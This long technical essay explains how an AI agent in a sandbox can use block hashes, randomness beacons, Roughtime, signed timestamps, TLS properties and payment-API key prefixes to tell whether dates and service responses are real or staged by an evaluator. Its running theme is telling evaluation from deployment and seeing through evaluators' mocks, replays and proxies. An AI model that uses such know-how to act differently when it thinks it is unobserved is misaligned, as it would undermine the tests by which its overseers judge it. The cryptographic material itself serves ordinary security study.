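*TrustedARI* found the existing protocols unsuitable for a routing service that helps build an agent's requests. Some would have exposed the agent's data to the router in plain text, and proving the entire request and response would have taken too much computation. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) has the agent record a TLS session and then prove that the server's response contained certain data, without revealing the rest. The steps it lists don't include a second party, but a client with the session keys can write a false response, encrypt it correctly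 and prove that it decrypts to the false text. The proof is therefore evidence of what the server sent only if somebody other than the client fixed the transcript before the client had the full keys.

A notarised transcript can also be old. A reviewer who acted as notary knows when the session took place because they took part in it. Anyone who receives the proof later has to rely on the notary's date, or on a nonce that they chose beforehand and that appears in the signed data. The next section covers two other ways to date a session, signed timestamps and public random values. Without such evidence, a notarised transcript has the same limit as a DNSSEC record, a package index or a signed refund. A signature without a nonce shows who produced the data and that nobody has changed it since, but not that it was produced during the present session.

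## Dating a session with block hashes and trusted timestamps

A signed refund confirmation without a nonce could be from today or last month, and the evaluator may have set the machine's clock to match the confirmation's date. To date a session, an agent or reviewer needs evidence that ties the session to events outside the sandbox.

### No earlier than, no later than

Any public value that nobody could have predicted gives a lower bound on the current date. For example, if the agent finds the winning numbers of a lottery draw on a web page, the draw has already happened, because nobody could have known the numbers beforehand.

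A timestamp gives a bound in the other direction, the latest date a document could have been written. If a notary stamps a contract on 3 May, the contract existed by then, but it could be ten years old.

A recording replayed at any later time still gives a valid lower bound on the current date. Suppose an evaluator records a session on 27 November 2026 that includes that day's lottery numbers, and replays it in March 2027. The agent can correctly conclude that the date is 27 November 2026 or later, but not that today is 27 November. Asking for newer numbers doesn't help, because the evaluator can record a month of draws and release each one three months late.

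To get an upper bound on the present, the agent needs a timestamp on something it has just created, such as a nonce. It sends 128 random bits to an honest time server, which returns a signed statement containing those bits and the time, say noon on 4 December. The statement can't be a recording of an earlier answer, because it contains the new bits. The agent must have chosen the bits by noon, and the answer can't have reached it before noon, so noon falls between the request and the answer.

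An evaluator can still pass the request on and hold the answer back for a month, so that the agent receives a genuine answer that is a month out of date. If the agent asks again, the second answer will be timestamped at least a month after the first, which exposes the delay. The agent can never rule out a delay in the latest answer, only in earlier ones.

The nonce also has to be random, but in a sandbox the evaluator controls the random number generator and can make it return the nonce from an old recording. Language models are poor at choosing random digits themselves. If the evaluator runs the model so that the same text always produces the same output, the model will write the same digits whenever it is given the same text.

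### The Bitcoin block header

Bitcoin is a digital currency whose public ledger consists of blocks of transactions. Computers called miners compete to add the next block, and one succeeds about every ten minutes. Each block has a header, and hashing it gives the block hash. Bitcoin Core's *CBlockHeader Class Reference*, part of the documentation for the main Bitcoin program, lists the header's six fields, which total 80 bytes.

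| Field | Bytes | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 4 | A number for the block format and the rules the miner supports |
| Previous block hash | 32 | The hash of the header before this one |
| Merkle root | 32 | A single hash that depends on every transaction in the block |
| Time | 4 | When the miner started hashing this header, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
| nBits | 4 | The target, in compressed form |
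| Nonce | 4 | A number the miner varies |

To test a header, a program hashes its 80 bytes twice with SHA-256 and reads the result as a number. The header passes if that number is no larger than the target. Nobody knows a way to aim for a small hash, so a miner whose header fails changes the nonce and tries again. The miner chooses this nonce rather than receiving it as a challenge, so it isn't evidence of freshness. The developer reference *Block Chain* explains that the nonce has only about 4.3 billion possible values, and that a miner who has tried them all can change the time or one of the transactions.

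Each header contains the hash of the previous one, so the headers form a chain. Blockstream's *Block Header* points out that anyone who changes an old header has to redo the work for every header after it.

Two rules limit how wrong a header's time can be. It must be later than the median time of the previous 11 blocks, which is usually about an hour old. The computers that check and pass on blocks also reject a header dated more than two hours ahead of their own clocks. A genuine header can therefore be about an hour behind the true time or two hours ahead of it. It is sometimes dated earlier than the block before it, so an agent shouldn't treat that as a sign of a fake. The agent can check the median rule from the headers alone, but the two-hour rule depends on the checker's clock, so it doesn't help if the evaluator sets that clock.

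### What a false header costs

Difficulty measures how much smaller the target is than the easiest one Bitcoin allows. At difficulty 1, about one hash in 2³² passes, so the expected number of attempts at difficulty D is D × 2³². According to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026), the difficulty rose to 145.09 trillion on 27 November 2026. The expected work for one header is then

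145.09 × 10¹² × 4.295 × 10⁹ ≈ 6.2 × 10²³ hashes.

All the world's miners together do this in ten minutes. It is about 4,500 times the work that Shirriff reported for 2014.

At this difficulty, a valid block hash begins with at least 19 zeros in hexadecimal. Such a hash in a tool's output is no evidence that the block is real, because anyone can type 19 zeros followed by 45 other digits. To check the hash, an agent needs the whole block header and a program it trusts to hash the header and compare the result, since models can't yet do the calculation reliably without tools.

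The checker also has to look at the target, because each header contains its own target in the nBits field. A forger can set nBits to the easiest allowed target and, within seconds, find a header that passes using an ordinary graphics card. A pass is meaningful only if the difficulty is close to the level the checker expects for the period, which is well over 100 trillion in 2026.

A miner who does this work on a valid block receives 3.125 new bitcoins plus fees, which BTC Mining Markets put at 0.61% of that amount for the second half of November, for a total of about 3.144 bitcoins. If the miner spends the same work on a false header, such as one dated a year ahead, the network rejects it, so the forgery costs roughly the lost reward. At the price of $59,818 given in Hostetler's *Current price of Bitcoin for Dec. 2, 2026* (2026), the reward was worth about $188,000. Two days later, the price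 was near $49,200, according to The Rio Times' *Bitcoin Sinks Below US$50,000, a 2-Year Low* (2026), and the reward was worth about $155,000.

An evaluator who wanted to fake a 2026 date during 2025 would have had to mine a false block header at 2025 prices. When bitcoin reached its record of about $126,200 in October 2025, one false header would have cost nearly $400,000. That is far more than most evaluators would pay to make a date look real, but a large AI company could afford it.

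### A false branch from a known header

A checker can make forgery harder by starting from a genuine header it already has and asking for every header since. Headers add up to only about 4.2 megabytes a year, so this is practical for a program.

Asking for a single header that follows the known one isn't enough, because the rules set no maximum gap between two blocks. For about the cost of one block reward, a forger could put a false header dated December 2026 directly after a genuine one from December 2025. A checker would notice the absurd one-year gap only by looking at the dates.

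A longer branch takes more computation to forge, but the forger can limit the increase by lowering the difficulty. Bitcoin adjusts the difficulty every 2,016 blocks. If the times in the block headers show that the last period took longer than two weeks, the difficulty falls in proportion, but never to less than a quarter of its previous value. The forger writes those times, so they can make each period appear to have taken eight weeks and cut the difficulty to a quarter each time.

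Suppose the checker knows the last header of 2025. MEXC's *Kesulitan Mining Bitcoin Mengalami Peningkatan Penyesuaian Terakhir di 2025* gives a difficulty of 148.2 trillion at that point and forecasts the next adjustment, at block 931,392, for 8 January 2026. About 1,100 blocks at full difficulty lie between that header and the adjustment, and each costs about $158,000 to mine at the price of 4 December.

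| Part of the false branch | Blocks | Difficulty, in trillions | Cost, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the first adjustment | 1,100 | 148.2 | 174 |
| Next period | 2,016 | 37.1 | 80 |
| Next period | 2,016 | 9.3 | 20 |
| Next period | 2,016 | 2.3 | 5 |
| Two more periods | 4,032 | 0.6, then 0.1 | 2 |

The total is about $280 million, and further periods add almost nothing. The cost depends on where the known header falls, because Bitcoin sets each new difficulty from the time in the last header of the old period. If the known header is the second-last before an adjustment, the forger writes the last header, needs only one block at full difficulty, and pays about $106 million in total. If the known header is the last, its genuine time keeps the next difficulty near the normal level, so the forger has to make all 2,016 blocks of the next period at that level and pays about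 $425 million in total. Someone with 1% of the world's mining capacity would also need more than three years to build the branch in the table.

A checker can recognise such a branch by its falling difficulty. By the branch's end, in late November 2026, the difficulty is about a thousandth of what it was in 2025. The real difficulty fell to 124.93 trillion in June and was back at 148.36 trillion in October, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026). The branch in the table is also too short, with about 11,000 blocks where the real chain has 47,500. But a known flaw in the way Bitcoin measures a period lets a forger repeat the fourfold falls without using up eight weeks of dates each time, so they can add as many low-difficulty blocks as they like. The checker should therefore add up the work instead of counting blocks. The rewards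 for the 47,500 real blocks come to about 149,000 bitcoins, or $7.3 billion at the price of 4 December, and a false branch with the same amount of work would cost about as much.

All of this depends on the checker knowing a recent header. A language model is most likely to remember the hash of the first block, from 2009, because it appears on so many web pages. Difficulty was 1 at the time, so a forger can build a long chain on that block with ordinary hardware. Remembering the approximate difficulty in 2025 would be more useful.

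### Randomness beacons

A randomness beacon publishes a new signed random value at fixed intervals. Anyone who sees a value knows that the current time is no earlier than when it was published. A beacon is more convenient for this than a block hash, but the checker has to trust whoever runs it.

NIST started its beacon in 2013, and the current design publishes 512 random bits every minute. Each message includes the time and the hash of an earlier message, so NIST can't quietly replace an old value once others have copied the later ones. But NIST generates each value before publishing it and could give it to someone early. This is unlikely for most evaluators, but NIST also houses a centre that tests AI models, and in that centre's tests the beacon and the evaluator would belong to the same organisation.

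drand spreads the trust over a group called the League of Entropy, which launched the beacon in 2019 and includes companies and universities such as Cloudflare and EPFL in Lausanne. Each member holds a share of one private key. In every round the members sign the round number with their shares, and once more than half have done so, anyone can combine the results into a single signature. The hash of that signature is the random value. Only one valid signature exists for each round number, so the members can't choose the outcome. The original network does this every 30 seconds and a newer one every 3 seconds.

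Checking a value requires only the group's public key and the round number, which corresponds to a fixed time. A minority of dishonest members cannot predict or forge a value, but a majority working together could compute next year's values today.

Bitcoin requires no trust in any particular signer, but its blocks arrive irregularly and their times are only accurate to within an hour or two. That is accurate enough to tell whether it is 2025 or 2026. All three sources publicly archive their old values, so an evaluator can put any past value into a mock or a recording.

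### Timestamps on given data

A client can timestamp a file without showing it to anyone by sending only the file's hash to a timestamping service. The service adds the time and signs the two together. But a dishonest service can sign any time.

Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed a way to expose backdating by a timestamping service in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991). Their service includes data from the previous client's timestamp in each new one, and later tells each client who came next. Suppose the service issued timestamps to Anna on Monday and Ben on Tuesday, and on Friday wants to sell Carl one dated Monday evening. Carl's timestamp would have to come between Anna's and Ben's, but Ben's already contains data from Anna's. Anyone who asks Ben can discover the fraud. To hide it, the service would have to invent a series of false clients. From 1995, Surety, the company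 the two founded, made this even harder by printing a summary hash in the New York Times every week.

RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, is much more common today, but it again requires the client to trust the service. The client sends a hash and, optionally, a nonce. The timestamp authority returns a signed token that contains the hash, the nonce, a serial number and the time. Software companies use these tokens to show that they signed a program before their certificate expired. An agent can use one to find out the current time, since the authority has to sign a value the agent has just chosen. The agent then has to check the authority's certificate chain, which in a sandbox depends on the evaluator's trust store.

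OpenTimestamps, which Peter Todd announced in 2016, relies on Bitcoin instead of an authority's signature. A server collects hashes from many clients, combines them into one hash as a certificate log does, and records the result in a Bitcoin transaction. Each client receives the short list of hashes that leads from its file to the Merkle root in a block header. The client can check the whole path itself, so it doesn't have to trust the server, but it usually has to wait a few hours for the block.

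OpenTimestamps can also date a nonce. If the agent submits a fresh nonce and later receives a path from it to a valid block header, a miner must have mined that header after the agent chose the nonce. The evaluator therefore can't use an old header or start forging a new one in advance. An evaluator with 1% of the world's mining capacity would need about 17 hours on average to forge a header and would lose a block reward. This gives the agent an upper bound on when it chose the nonce without having to trust any signer.

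A reviewer can combine both kinds of evidence to date a saved session. The agent puts the latest drand value into its refund request, and the payment company signs a response that covers the request. When the session ends, the evaluator gets a timestamp on the hash of the log. The company must have signed the response between the drand round and the timestamp. The dates of unsigned parts of the log are less certain, because the evaluator could have written them at any time before the timestamp.

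### Roughtime

Roughtime is a protocol for getting the approximate time from a server in a form that the server can't later deny. Google engineers devised it, and Ladd and Dansarie (2026), in *Roughtime*, specify a version for general use on the internet. It has to work even for machines that have no idea of the date. Such machines are stuck, because they need the date to check certificates and need certificates to get the date securely from other services. An agent that doesn't trust its clock has the same problem. The exchange works like this:

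1. The client sends 32 random bytes as a nonce, along with a code for the server key it expects.
2. The server hashes this request and others that have just arrived, and combines the hashes into one.
3. The server signs that hash, the time, and a radius in seconds that indicates how accurate the time is.
4. The reply contains the signed data, the hashes that link the client's request to it, and a certificate for the signing key. The server's long-term key signed the certificate, which is valid only between two given times.
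5. The client checks both signatures, checks that the time falls within the certificate's limits, and uses the hashes to confirm that the signed data covers its own request.

If the reply contains the time 1796385600 and a radius of 3, the server is claiming that it handled the request within three seconds of noon UTC on 4 December 2026. Ladd and Dansarie note that a valid reply proves only that the server vouched for the time, not that the time is correct.

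To detect a server that gives a false time, the client queries at least three servers run by different organisations, then queries them again in the same order. It makes each new nonce by hashing the previous server's reply with fresh random bytes, which proves the order of the replies. Suppose server A returns 12:00 and server B, queried next, returns 11:00. B's signed reply depends on A's, so B must have replied later, and one of the two times is wrong. If B had returned 13:00 instead, the first pass would have shown no conflict, but the second would, because A would return 12:00 after B's 13:00. The client can send the signed replies as evidence to whoever maintains the server list.

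This protects against a dishonest time server, but an evaluator who controls the client can replace the list of servers and keys with their own. It would help if the model remembered a server's key. The design calls for long-term keys that ideally never change during a server's lifetime, and a message on the operators' mailing list, *proto roughtime*, reports that the server at roughtime.se still uses the same public key. A model is more likely to remember such a key correctly than a web server's key, but it still needs a program to check the signature.

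An agent could easily misread two features of Roughtime. Honest servers are supposed to send a small share of replies with an invalid signature and a wrong time, so that clients that skip the signature check will fail and their developers will notice. An invalid reply may therefore come from a genuine server. Servers also don't send error messages. If a request is malformed or specifies a key the server doesn't have, the server doesn't reply, which looks the same as a firewall blocking the request.

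The IESG, which approves internet standards, approved Roughtime as an experimental protocol on 17 March 2026. By the end of that month the protocol was awaiting final editing, and the finished standard doesn't seem to have appeared by early December, but servers have been running for years. When forwarding the announcement, McDonald (2026) described the protocol in *Document Action* as already widely deployed by cloud companies and content delivery networks, and as accurate to about ten seconds, which is enough for checking certificates.

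Many sandboxes allow only web traffic and would block Roughtime's usual port. IETF's *Taistamp* (May 2026), a proposal, would serve the time over HTTP, with an optional signature that covers the client's nonce. It publishes the keys in DNS, so an evaluator who controls name resolution could substitute a different key unless the client checks DNSSEC.

### If signatures become less reliable

Roughtime, drand, the NIST beacon and RFC 3161 all depend on public-key signatures. On 2 December 2026, three US government bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA also told operators of classified and military networks to remove several cryptographic methods, including some that secure websites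 and sign software, but didn't say anyone had broken them.

The agencies haven't disclosed what the companies found. An official said it was not the theoretical work that Anthropic had published that week, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) said they had no evidence of AI cracking modern encryption. So for now, a valid signature on a timestamp is as trustworthy as it was in November. Ladd and Dansarie expect quantum computers to eventually break the signature scheme that Roughtime uses, and plan for a later version of Roughtime to replace that scheme.

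A break in Bitcoin's signatures could make block headers cheap to forge, although headers and linked timestamps look safer because checking them requires only a hash function. Owners use these signatures to prove their right to spend bitcoins, so a break could make bitcoins nearly worthless. The cost of forging a header depends on the price of bitcoin, and after such a collapse mining capacity would be cheap to hire. The Rio Times links part of the fall in price after 2 December to the warning, although nobody had demonstrated an attack on Bitcoin.

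### A model trained to 2025 meets a date in 2026

Suppose a model's training data end in 2025 and the clock in its sandbox reads noon on 4 December 2026. The agent should expect a date like this before it has checked anything. Companies usually release a model months after its training data end, and people then use it for a year or more, so a model like this will do most of its work in 2026 or later. Even so, some agents in 2026 treated the year alone as a sign of simulation.

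The table shows what each piece of evidence adds, assuming that the program doing the check is honest.

| Evidence | What the agent can conclude | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The clock | Nothing, if the evaluator may have set it | Any date after training |
| A printed hash with 19 zeros | Nothing | Any date after training |
| One valid header dated 27 November 2026, at difficulty 145 trillion | It is 27 November or later, unless somebody gave up a block reward | Any later date |
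| All headers since a known one from 2025, at normal difficulty | The same, but a forgery would cost billions of dollars | Any later date |
| The drand value for noon on 4 December | It is noon or later, unless most of the group's members colluded | Any later date |
| A Roughtime reply for noon that covers the agent's nonce | The agent chose the nonce at about noon on 4 December, if the server is honest | A delay in delivering the reply |

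An agent that remembers roughly how many blocks Bitcoin had in early 2026 can also estimate the date by counting the blocks added since then. Block 977,760 comes 46,368 blocks after the one that MEXC expected on 8 January. At 144 blocks a day, that is 322 days later, on 26 November. BTC Mining Markets recorded the block on 27 November.

If the agent only doubts that 2026 has arrived, a lower bound on the date is enough, and a recording works as well as a live connection. A valid header dated 27 November 2026 makes it very unlikely that the year is still 2025, even if the evaluator saved that header months ago. The agent needs a nonce when it must rule out a date later than the one shown. For example, if the user's permission to issue refunds runs out on 5 December, a Roughtime reply can show that the permission was still valid when the agent asked, but the header and the drand value can't.

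## What a live proxy can change, and the mechanisms compared

A signed answer containing the agent's nonce shows that the genuine service answered during the session, but not what the answer passed through on the way. Cryptographers call this the relay problem, and a longer nonce wouldn't solve it.

### Two grandmasters and a jeweller

*Security of Distance-Bounding*, a 2017 survey by Avoine, Bingöl and colleagues, traces the problem to a chess puzzle that John Conway described in 1976. A beginner plays two grandmasters by post, black against one and white against the other. She sends the first grandmaster's opening move to the second as her own, sends the second's reply to the first, and so on. The grandmasters are really playing each other, so she either wins one game and loses the other or draws both. Each grandmaster can correctly conclude that a very strong player chose the moves, but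 is wrong about who it was.

*Special Uses and Abuses of the Fiat-Shamir Passport Protocol* (Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio, 1987) applied the same trick to an identity scheme designed by Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir. In that scheme, a customer's card proves that it holds a secret number without revealing it. In a toy version, all arithmetic is modulo 77, the secret is 10, and the customer's public number is its square, 23.

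1. The card picks a random number, 5, and sends its square, 25.
2. The shop sends a random bit, 0 or 1.
3. If the bit is 0, the card sends 5. If it is 1, the card sends 5 × 10 = 50.
4. The shop squares the answer. For a 1, the result should equal 25 × 23, which is 36 modulo 77, and 50² is also 36.

A cheat who doesn't know the secret can prepare for one value of the bit but not both, so the chance of passing twenty rounds is about one in a million. Shamir said that he could visit a Mafia-owned store a million times and its owners still couldn't impersonate him.

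Desmedt and colleagues replied by describing an attack they called the mafia fraud. A customer pays in a Mafia-owned restaurant while a member of the gang chooses a diamond at a jeweller's. A secret radio link carries the jeweller's bits to the restaurant, where the customer's card answers them, and carries the answers back. The jeweller's check passes even though the gang never learns the card's secret. Without the secret, the gang can't repeat the fraud after the customer has left.

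The numbers 25, 1 and 50 would be the same wherever the card was and however many machines had copied them. A correct answer proves that the card took part, but not that it is in the jeweller's shop. The fraud fails if the jeweller also checks the customer against a reliable physical description, because the radio link can't change what the customer looks like.

Later researchers carried out relay attacks on door passes, car keys and payment cards. Avoine and colleagues describe the payment card attack: the customer puts a card into a rigged terminal that shows a small amount, while the attacker's accomplice buys something expensive elsewhere. The customer types the PIN, and the genuine card authorises the expensive purchase. The cryptography between card and merchant works correctly, but it doesn't cover the amount on the terminal's display. An agent is in a similar position if the harness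 shows it one amount and sends the payment company another.

A proxy can relay a TLS handshake in the same way, but the server's signature also covers the key exchange. A proxy that only copies the handshake therefore doesn't obtain the keys, and the encrypted connection still ends at the genuine server.

### What a forwarding proxy can do

A forwarding proxy can block a service by refusing the connection or discarding the encrypted bytes. It can also delay an answer for as long as both ends keep the connection open, because TLS doesn't timestamp records, the units in which it sends data.

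The IETF's TLS standard warns that the size and timing of messages, which the proxy can log, may reveal their contents, especially if there are only a few possibilities. An evaluator with an account at the payment company can send a balance query and a refund, note their lengths, and then recognise the agent's refunds by length. TLS allows programs to hide lengths with padding but doesn't require it.

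Because the proxy usually knows the server's name, it can send some hosts' traffic to the real service and other hosts' traffic to mocks. Suppose the agent reads customers' complaints on a helpdesk at a domain the evaluator owns and pays refunds through pay.example. The helpdesk can be a mock with a valid public certificate, while the payment company is real. Both connections then pass every check, even though the customer asking for a 40-euro refund doesn't exist. The proxy can only divide traffic by host, so if balance queries and refunds both go to pay.example, it has to send the whole connection to either the real service or a mock.

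The evaluator can also cut the connection just before an action, without decrypting anything. The agent's command passes through the harness before it runs, so the harness can recognise the refund command and tell the proxy to disconnect. Zhang and colleagues' interceptor works inside the browser and can block only one request, whereas a forwarding proxy has to stop everything on the connection.

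If the proxy cuts the connection before the refund request leaves, no refund takes place. If it cuts the connection after the request has left but before the answer returns, the customer gets the money but the agent gets no confirmation. The agent may see the same error in both cases. TLS has a closing message that lets each side detect when a connection has ended early, but this tells the agent only that some data may be missing. An agent that tries again could refund the customer twice, so it should first check whether the refund exists.

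### Why it can't change 40 to 50

Encryption alone would not protect the amount. The usual TLS 1.3 ciphers combine each bit of the message with a secret bit, so flipping a bit of the encrypted data flips the same bit of the message. The characters "4" and "5" differ by one bit, so if encryption were the only protection, a proxy that knew where the amount was could change 40 euros to 50 without reading it.

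To prevent this, the sender computes a check value, usually 16 bytes long, over each encrypted record with the secret key. The proxy can't compute the right value for a changed record. When the check fails, the IETF standard requires the receiver to close the connection, so the agent gets an error instead of a false amount.

The proxy can't silently remove a request from the middle of a connection either. Both sides count the records from zero, and each record's encryption depends on its number, which isn't sent. Suppose the agent sends a balance query as record 0, the refund as record 1 and another balance query as record 2. If the proxy discards record 1, the server tries to decrypt record 2 as record 1. Decryption fails, and the server closes the connection. Repeating a record or swapping two has the same result.

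Many command-line programs open a new connection for each request, so a proxy can block one request by blocking its connection, without affecting later requests. It still can't fake an answer to the blocked request.

These protections work only while the connection's keys stay secret, and the evaluator controls the machine that holds one copy. Browsers and curl can write the keys to a file for debugging if the user sets an environment variable. A proxy that reads this file promptly could decrypt and rewrite records even though the certificate chain is genuine and the pin matches. Developers routinely read traffic this way, but rewriting it during the session would take special software, so most evaluators would find it much easier to use an interception authority.

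A proxy can sometimes replay the agent's own request to the server. A client that has connected to a server before may be able to save time by sending a request with its first message. TLS doesn't guarantee that the server will accept such a request only once. The IETF standard gives a duplicated money transfer as an example of the danger, and forbids clients to send anything this way that would be unsafe to repeat. The first request from a fresh container can't be sent this way, because the container hasn't connected to the server before.

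### Timing the answer

Relaying a message takes time, so timing the replies might reveal a relay that cryptography can't detect. Stefan Brands and David Chaum proposed such a test, called distance bounding, in 1993. A door sends a card one random bit, and the card immediately combines it with a secret bit chosen in advance and returns the result. The door times each answer, and after many rounds the card signs all the bits. A relay that waits for the genuine card answers late, and one that answers without waiting has to guess and is wrong half the time.

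The test works because no signal travels faster than light:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the signal travelling out and back. Avoine and colleagues first subtract the time the card needs to compute its answer. A checker that doesn't know that time can skip the subtraction, and the result is still a valid upper limit on the distance.

Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres per second. If an answer arrives by fibre 40 milliseconds after the request, whatever produced it was at most 200,000 × 0.040 ÷ 2 = 4,000 kilometres away. London and New York are about 5,570 kilometres apart, so a round trip by fibre takes at least 56 milliseconds. But a strict test has to use the speed of radio waves in air, almost 300,000 kilometres per second, because a relay may use radio instead of fibre. This raises the limit for a 40-millisecond answer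 to almost 6,000 kilometres, which puts New York within range of London.

A web request on a new connection usually needs three round trips to the server: one to open the connection, one for the TLS handshake, and one for the request and its answer. The limit is then

distance ≤ signal speed × total time ÷ (2 × number of round trips)

If all three round trips together take 40 milliseconds, the server can be at most about 1,330 kilometres away over fibre. A server 4,000 kilometres away needs at least 120 milliseconds to answer on a new connection. But opening a connection involves no cryptography, so a nearby proxy can do it on the server's behalf. Only the other two round trips have to reach a machine with the server's keys, so a total of 40 milliseconds only shows that this machine is within 2,000 kilometres.

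Real services often answer quickly. Content delivery networks keep copies of pages in many cities and answer from the nearest one. A refund can't come from such a copy, but the payment company's servers may be in the same data centre as the agent's sandbox, where a round trip can take less than a millisecond. One agent in 2026 thought a reply in 0.155 seconds was too fast to be real, but light can travel through fibre to a server 15,500 kilometres away and back in that time. An agent can conclude that a reply was impossibly fast only if it knows that the service has no server close enough, and an evaluator can remove even that clue by adding a delay to the mock.

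A quick handshake followed by a slow answer can look like interception, because a nearby intercepting proxy would complete the handshake and then forward the request to a distant server. Content delivery networks cause the same pattern in ordinary use when their nearest machine completes the handshake and then fetches the answer from the company's own servers.

To detect a relay by timing, the checker has to know how long an answer takes without one. A proxy in the sandbox's own data centre might add a millisecond, while the time a payment company takes to process a refund can easily vary by 20 milliseconds, long enough for a signal to make a detour of 2,000 kilometres each way. Even a card's timing varies too much if it has to compute a signature during the timed exchange. Avoine and colleagues give the example of a card that takes 100 milliseconds and varies by 0.1%, or 0.1 milliseconds,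 in which light travels 30 kilometres (they print 30,000, which must be a slip). Ordinary messages, with their headers and error checks, also give an attacker time to start relaying before the whole message has arrived. Distance bounding therefore uses single bits and the simplest possible calculation.

The door in Brands and Chaum's test has its own clock, but the agent uses the evaluator's. An evaluator can pause the sandbox, spend five seconds getting an answer, and resume it with the clock set so that only five milliseconds seem to have passed. A reviewer who measures from their own computer avoids this problem but still has to account for nearby servers and irregular processing times.

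Distance bounding was also designed for a different situation, where the card should be next to the door and any long detour is suspicious. Messages to the payment company have to travel over the internet, and routers relay them even when nobody is running a test. Timing can't exclude such a relay, but an agent usually only needs to know whether anything on the route can read or change the refund. Certificates, pins and signatures are much better evidence of that.

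### The mechanisms compared

The table compares what an evaluator can do against each kind of evidence. Every row except the first assumes that the checking program is honest and that the agent sees its real output. "Alter" means changing genuine data on its way to the agent without the check failing.

| Evidence | Forge | Replay | Relay | Alter | What the agent must assume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
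| Printed result, such as "verification OK" | Yes, by typing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | The evaluator is honest |
| Accepted chain to a private authority | Yes, with the authority's key | Yes, by sending old responses over a new connection | Yes | Yes | Whoever holds the authority's key is honest |
| Accepted chain to a public authority | Only with the server's key, control of the domain or a wrongly issued certificate | No | Yes | No | Nobody has changed the trust store or copied the connection's keys |
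| Pinned connection | Only with the pinned key, or a certificate issued under it | No | Yes | No | The pin is correct, the client enforces it, and nobody has copied the connection's keys |
| Message with a shared-secret code | Yes, with the secret | Yes, if the time in it still looks recent | Yes | Yes, with the secret | The evaluator doesn't have the secret |
| Record with a public-key signature but no nonce | No | Yes, until any expiry date on the machine's clock | Yes | Not the signed parts | The public key belongs to the service, and only the service has the private key |
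| Block header | Yes, for about one block reward | Yes | Yes | Only by redoing the work | The checker knows roughly what the difficulty should be |
| Beacon value | Only with the operator's key, or help from most of a group's members | Yes | Yes | No | The beacon's key is correct, and its operators are honest |
| Signed timestamp containing the agent's nonce | Only with the time server's key | No | Yes, and the evaluator can hold it back | No | The nonce is random, the server's key is correct, and the server gives the right time |

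An evaluator can relay every kind of evidence in the table, since it is all data that a machine can copy. The mechanisms differ in the other columns. For example, a pinned connection and a signed timestamp both resist replay, but only the pinned connection protects the refund confirmation, because the timestamp covers just the nonce and the time.

Evidence from different rows can be combined if it covers the same data. For example, a signed confirmation that includes the agent's nonce resists alteration and replay even behind an interception authority. But a valid block header from one website does not help show that an unsigned confirmation from another is genuine, because the proxy may have sent the first request to a real service and the second to a mock.

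An agent can also lose the protection of a public certificate chain by switching off validation to get past a certificate error, as curl's -k option allows. The connection is still encrypted, but the server may be an impostor. IETF's *RFC 9846* (2026), the current TLS standard, notes that such a connection has no protection against an active attacker in the middle unless the client authenticates the server in some other way.

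None of these mechanisms helps if the genuine service is cooperating with the evaluator. A payment company testing agents on its own product, for example, can sign a confirmation of a refund that never took place. In the literature on relays, Avoine and colleagues describe a similar case, terrorist fraud, in which the owner of the genuine card helps the attacker without handing over the key.

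## What a genuine service shows about deployment

Suppose the refund agent has the best evidence it can get. An honest client has accepted a public certificate chain for pay.example, the key matches a reliable pin, and the payment company has signed a message that confirms the 40-euro refund and includes the agent's nonce. The agent can be confident that the payment company answered during the session and that nobody changed the amount in transit.

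The agent can also expect the refund to have real effects, because payment companies mostly confirm refunds when money moves. This is less certain, since the same servers also handle simulated payments. The evidence is much weaker on whether the agent is deployed or being tested. It rules out a test that imitates the payment company, but the agent would see the same certificates and signatures in a test that uses the real one.

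### Test modes on genuine hosts

A request to Stripe's genuine servers may not move any real money. Stripe's *API Reference* gives a single address for requests, api.stripe.com. Each request includes an API key, a secret string that identifies the account. The key determines whether Stripe runs the request live or in a sandbox, an isolated test environment on Stripe's own servers. According to Stripe's *Sandboxes*, card networks and payment providers don't process sandbox payments. An agent that requests a refund in a sandbox therefore gets a response over a connection with Stripe's real certificate, but no money moves.

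A genuine service's test mode can also return realistic responses. Stripe's *Test your integration* lists card numbers that simulate successful payments, declines, disputes and refunds. For example, 4242 4242 4242 4242 simulates a successful Visa charge. Speed, another payment company, uses the same addresses and enforces the same rate limits for test and live requests, according to its *Test & live mode*. So neither a declined card nor a "too many requests" error is evidence that payments are real.

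The API key is much better evidence. Stripe's secret test keys start with "sk_test_" and its live ones with "sk_live_". Many of its records, including payments, also have a "livemode" field. An agent that can see its key should check the prefix before it examines certificates. But the agent may not see the key, either because a proxy adds it outside the sandbox, as in Cloudflare's credential injection, or because the harness runs the refund tool without exposing the key.

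An intercepting proxy can also replace a live key with a test key and then change "livemode" in the response from false to true. A proxy that only forwards encrypted traffic can't do this, so if the agent's own client sends a live key over an unintercepted connection, the agent can rule out test mode. In this case, a certificate does help show whether a call has real effects, but only in combination with the key.

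A test key doesn't show that anyone is testing the agent. Stripe's page on sandboxes has a note for coding agents, which tells them how to create an anonymous sandbox with working keys and no account registration. An agent that follows this advice while building a shop's checkout page is doing ordinary work. All four situations below can have the same certificate chain:

| | The refund moves money | The refund moves no money |
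|---|---|---|
| Deployment | The agent refunds a shop's customer | The agent tries out a checkout page in a Stripe sandbox |
| Test | The agent refunds the evaluator's own card from the evaluator's live account | The agent refunds an invented customer in a Stripe sandbox |

### Tests on the live internet

An evaluator can also open ordinary accounts on real platforms. The account holder may be fictional, but an email the agent sends from the account will reach its recipient.

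*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) describes a test that relied almost entirely on real services. The researchers gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 a virtual Mac and accounts with GitHub, Gmail and Apple's developer programme, and asked it to publish a simple iPhone app. In about 45 minutes the agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app for review. Apple approved the app ten days later, and it went live in the App Store.

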